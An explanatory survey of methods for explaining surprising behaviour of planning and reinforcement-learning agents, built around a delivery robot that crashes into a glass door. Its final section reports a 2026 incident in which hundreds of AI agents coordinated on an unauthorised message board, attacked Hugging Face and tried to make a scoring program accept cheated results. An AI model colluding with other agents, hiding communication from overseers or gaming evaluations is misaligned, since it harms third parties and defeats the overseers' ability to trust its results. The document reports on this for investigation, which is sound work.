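In *Learning Unknown Event Models*, Molineaux and Aha (2014) treat failed abduction as evidence of an unknown event. Their agent, FoolMeTwice, plans with explicit symbolic rules and stores the state it expects after each action. When an observation contradicts an expectation, the agent can revise its account of the past by adding a known event, removing one, or assuming that something was different at the start.

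Each of these repairs adds a penalty of 1. The agent can also leave the contradiction unexplained and insert a "patch", a placeholder event that changes the fact in question and adds a penalty of 10. It then chooses the account with the lowest total penalty. A patch in that account shows roughly when an unknown event happened and which fact it changed.

Because known causes have lower costs, the robot can overlook an unforeseen one. Suppose its model contains the rule that wheels slip on wet floors. It can then explain the crash by assuming that the floor was wet and that the wheels slipped. This explanation has a cost of 2, while an unknown event has a cost of 10. The robot will keep choosing the wet-floor explanation unless another observation shows that the floor was dry. Molineaux and Aha acknowledge that ambiguous observations can lead the agent to accept a wrong explanation and miss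 the chance to learn.

When the best account contains a patch, the agent tries to learn what triggers the unknown event. For each surprise, it collects the states in which the event could have happened. It treats the states outside all of these collections as counterexamples. It then searches for conditions that hold in at least one state of every collection and in none of the counterexamples. It adds a new event to its model, with these conditions as the trigger and the surprising fact as the effect. If the new event later causes contradictions, the agent can discard it, with a penalty of 5, and learn again.

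They tested this in two simulated worlds, each with one event missing from the agent's model. In MudWorld, a robot crosses a grid of 36 squares and moves at half speed in mud. It can't see mud, but it receives a signal on squares next to mud. In the other world, satellites take pictures, and very bright objects break their lenses. The brightness is hidden, but bright objects cause a visible flare during calibration.

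FoolMeTwice trained on five scenarios and tried to complete 25 test scenarios, with ten repetitions per world. Its plans took significantly less time after a single training scenario. Molineaux and Aha report a gain of more than 90% after five training scenarios, relative to an agent with a complete model. They measured how long the plans took but not whether the learned events were true, and they note that even inaccurate models may improve plans.

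In both worlds, the agent could observe a sign of the hidden cause, but the robot has no such sign for the glass door. It might learn that it gets stuck at doorway A, but it also gets through whenever the door is open, so the same condition holds among the counterexamples. No combination of its existing terms separates the cases unless something else, such as the time of day, happens to coincide with the closed door. The method can only combine existing terms into a new event, so it can't add a missing term such as "glass".

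FoolMeTwice also requires deterministic events and can't learn conditions that involve numbers. If its search for an explanation stops too early, it may attribute what happened to an unknown event when a known one would explain it. To use it with a deep network, an engineer would need to run a symbolic model alongside the network and translate the robot's observations into that model's terms.

### When the user is surprised and the agent is not

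Some methods explain behaviour that surprises a person even though everything went as the agent expected. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) presents one for robots whose software stores beliefs, goals and plans explicitly. The method includes a simple model of the user that lists which actions she expects after each action. When the robot adopts a plan, one algorithm marks the actions likely to surprise her. Before the robot performs a marked action, another algorithm collects the conditions that led to it and the later actions meant to change those conditions.

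If the engineers gave the delivery robot a glass sensor and a belief about whether the door is closed, the robot could explain to a visitor why it turned away from a doorway that looked open. It could say that the glass door is closed and that it is going to reception to have the door opened. The same method could not have explained the first crash, because the robot had no such belief at the time.

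Model reconciliation starts from the difference between the agent's model and the user's. Baier and colleagues describe it as correcting the user's misunderstanding of the task or the robot, and they find that researchers have transferred very little of this work from planning to reinforcement learning. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) attempts such a transfer. It proposes adding explanation nodes to Bayesian networks, which represent how variables depend on one another, but leaves experiments on explanations to future work.

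Reconciliation works well for the visitor who doesn't see the glass, because adding a closed door to her picture of the building makes the robot's detour sensible. At the first crash, however, she may know about the door while the robot's model lacks it. A method that assumes the robot's model is correct would then remove the door from her picture. This explains the robot's action only if she is told that the robot's model had no door, since it would be false to say that the building had none.

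### Changing the environment until the behaviour makes sense

Keren, Kolumbus and colleagues proposed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Explanation via Model Transforms* (2021) to explain surprising behaviour by changing the model of the environment. Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, developed the idea further. The method takes a model *M* of the environment, a description of what the user expected, and a list of possible changes to the model, called transforms. It looks for a sequence of transforms that turns *M* into *M′* such that

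- an agent trained in *M′* does what the user expected, in every state where she had an expectation, and
- the distance d(M, M′) is as small as possible.

In the experiments, the distance is the number of single elements that change.

In their example, a user expects a taxi to drive straight to its passenger, but it goes somewhere else first. The method removes the walls from the model and retrains the taxi, which still makes the detour. It then removes the need for fuel, and the retrained taxi goes straight to the passenger, so the user had probably overlooked the fuel.

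The search tries single changes first, then combinations in order of size. With 20 possible changes, there are 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,350 combinations of up to three, even if their order doesn't matter, and each may require training a new agent. Training took between 600,000 and a million episodes in each environment. To save time, Finkelstein and colleagues start from the policy the agent has already learned and first update it in the states that a change affects. They also test groups of changes together, so if removing all the walls makes no difference, the method skips removing single walls.

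The experiments covered 12 environments, two of them with several agents. The full search came closest to the expected behaviour but took more than seven times as long as the fastest version in one environment. The fastest version still scored 84% in its worst single-agent environment. With several agents, its faster search lowered the score by as much as 10%. The paper's text defines this score as the share of states in which the agent does what the user expected, but the captions describe it as the share of problems solved.

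The experiments used a program in place of human users. It planned perfectly but with an incomplete view of the environment, for instance without the fuel rule. The list of transforms included ignoring such rules, so in such cases the right answer was already on the list. The experiments therefore show that the method can find a known omission among many candidates, which is easier than identifying one that nobody listed.

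For the glass door, the engineer would start from the robot's own model, which has no door, and look for a change that makes the robot stop as the visitor expected. Making the doorway impassable would work, and so would putting a person in it. Both are single changes, so the method gives no basis for choosing the true explanation, and she would have to check both against the building. Like link scores, the method describes a retrained agent, not the network that crashed.

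### Remembering a similar case

People often explain a surprise by recalling a similar one. Blakeman and Mareschal (2022), in *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, give an agent a memory that could support this. Next to the usual network, a second component stores individual states and their values, and it favours states that the network evaluates badly. For each new state, the agent finds the closest memory and calculates

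V = β · V_memory + (1 − β) · V_network,

where β is close to 1 if the memory is very similar and falls exponentially with distance.

Suppose the robot has stored the crash with a value of −50, and its network still gives the doorway a value of 8. If the robot approaches again and β is 0.82, the combined value is 0.82 × (−50) + 0.18 × 8 ≈ −39.6. The robot now has a reason to turn round, and the engineer can trace that reason to the stored memory of the crash.

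Blakeman and Mareschal instead use the memories to summarise how the agent solves a task. They run the trained agent once more and record each memory it uses, together with the action it takes. They discard entries with β of 0.5 or below and keep only the strongest entry for each memory. In two grid worlds and a version of Mountain Car with continuous actions, this produced short lists of decisions. They judged the lists by inspection and found that those from the grid worlds contained the essential decisions. The same Mountain Car agent produced different lists from different starting points, so a list describes one run and not the whole policy.

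These lists don't explain surprises, although the memory is a natural place to look for them because it prioritizes badly evaluated states. Similarity depends on the state description, so the robot's memory of the crash matches a free doorway as well as a closed glass door. Saying that the current state resembles the crash would be true of the robot's readings in both cases, but it wouldn't identify the cause.

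### Changes that produce no surprise

Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, classifies such changes, which he calls novelties. A novelty can affect objects or the agent's actions, and it can concern a property of one thing or a relation between several. He also sorts novelties by how they change the best solution. His examples with doors and keys suggest when an agent would notice them:

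| Novelty | Example | Would the old behaviour reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier: the best solution gets longer | A door that needed one key now needs two | Yes, the door stays shut |
| Delta: the best solution stays equally long | The door now needs a different key | Yes, the old key fails |
| Shortcut: the best solution gets shorter | A locked door is now unlocked | Only if the agent tries it without the key |

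The closed glass door is a barrier, so the robot runs into it. If the owner removed a wall instead, the robot might keep taking its old route for years. All its predictions would come true, so a method that explains only contradicted predictions would find nothing to explain. In one of Balloch's tests, lava that had been deadly became safe to walk on, but Dreamer, an agent that learns a neural model of its world, never found the shortcut across it.

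Balloch's own agent, WorldCloner, did find it. It learns symbolic rules about how the world changes, such as one for a key opening a door, and uses them to detect novelties and practise in a simulation of the changed world. When an observation conflicts with a rule, WorldCloner splits the rule and adds another for the new case. Comparing the rules from before and after the change would give an engineer a draft explanation of what changed. However, the tests measured how quickly the agents recovered, and Dreamer recovered faster than WorldCloner when the door needed a different key.

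Balloch assumes that the number of actions and the size of the observations stay the same. The robot can adapt to the glass door under this assumption because its position is already part of its state, so it can learn to avoid that doorway. But "this doorway is bad" is a poor explanation because it implies that the robot would be safe at an identical glass door elsewhere, and that it should avoid this doorway even when the door is open.

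### When the set of states grows

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, drop the assumption that the agent knows every state in advance. Their agent begins with an "aware domain", the states for which it has values. When it reaches a state outside this domain, it adds the state to the domain permanently. Because it has no information about the new state's value, it initially assigns the average value of the states already in the domain. If those are three states worth 8, 7 and 3 points, the new one starts at 6.

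The learning algorithm needs estimates at least as high as the true values, so that it doesn't overlook good options. To guarantee this when the average value of known states is used as the estimate for unknown ones, Zhu and colleagues assume that, with high probability, unknown states are worth no more than that average. They call this the homeland condition. Multiplying the average by any number below 1 could break the guarantee.

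They also prove a limit on regret, the total reward that the agent loses compared with the best policy while it learns. With *S* states, *A* actions, *T* episodes and *H* steps per episode, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it is

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T.

The last term accounts for the extra loss from starting without all the states. Like the first term, it grows only with the square root of *T*, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Zhu and colleagues therefore call the result comparable with methods that know all the states. The last term is still √(HS/A) times as large as the first, or about 41 times as large with 20 steps, 500 states and six actions. These terms give an upper limit, so the actual loss may be much smaller.

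This model keeps the set of actions fixed and requires the agent to recognize when a state is new. The robot can't do this in front of the closed glass door, because it has met that state thousands of times, so its aware domain wouldn't grow. It lacks a variable, and adding a variable changes more than adding a state does.

Adding a yes-or-no variable for transparent barriers splits every existing state in two, so 1,000 states become 2,000. Old recordings don't show whether a barrier was present. The engineer can enter "no barrier" for all trips before the owner installed the door, but for later trips she needs some other record of when it was closed. Until she has labeled the recordings, she can't recalculate the arrows of the policy map or the frequencies behind a fidelity score.

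The robot still drove on because the readings were clear. That explanation of its action holds because the old network doesn't receive the new variable. The outcome needs a new explanation, since the same action on the same readings now leads to a corridor or a crash depending on the barrier. A method for adaptation can stop once the robot earns its usual reward again, but an explanation also needs a name for the new variable, a way to measure it, and predictions that could fail. This explanation predicts that a robot with the old network will crash into a new glass door on another floor but stop at a frosted one that its sensors detect.

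### Explaining unexpected conduct by a group of agents

In the summer of 2026, people had to explain largely by hand why agents run by OpenAI had jointly attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the six days that two staff members of the evaluation organisation METR and one of Redwood Research spent at OpenAI trying to understand the agents' behaviour. Their evidence included transcripts of individual agents and messages that agents had exchanged on a shared board without permission. About 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, which also reports that 7% of the examined transcripts were fakes. An agent's written reasoning can be wrong about the cause of its behaviour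 even when the transcript is genuine, which gave the investigators a further reason not to rely on any single transcript. They inferred that the agents wanted to understand how a test's scoring program worked. At the level of the group, Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes a joint effort over several days to make that program accept results obtained by cheating. A shared aim doesn't establish why each agent joined in, and neither account explains where the motive came from. METR wants fuller investigations to examine whether such behaviour goes back to particular training runs and whether the developer's planned remedies would address that cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.
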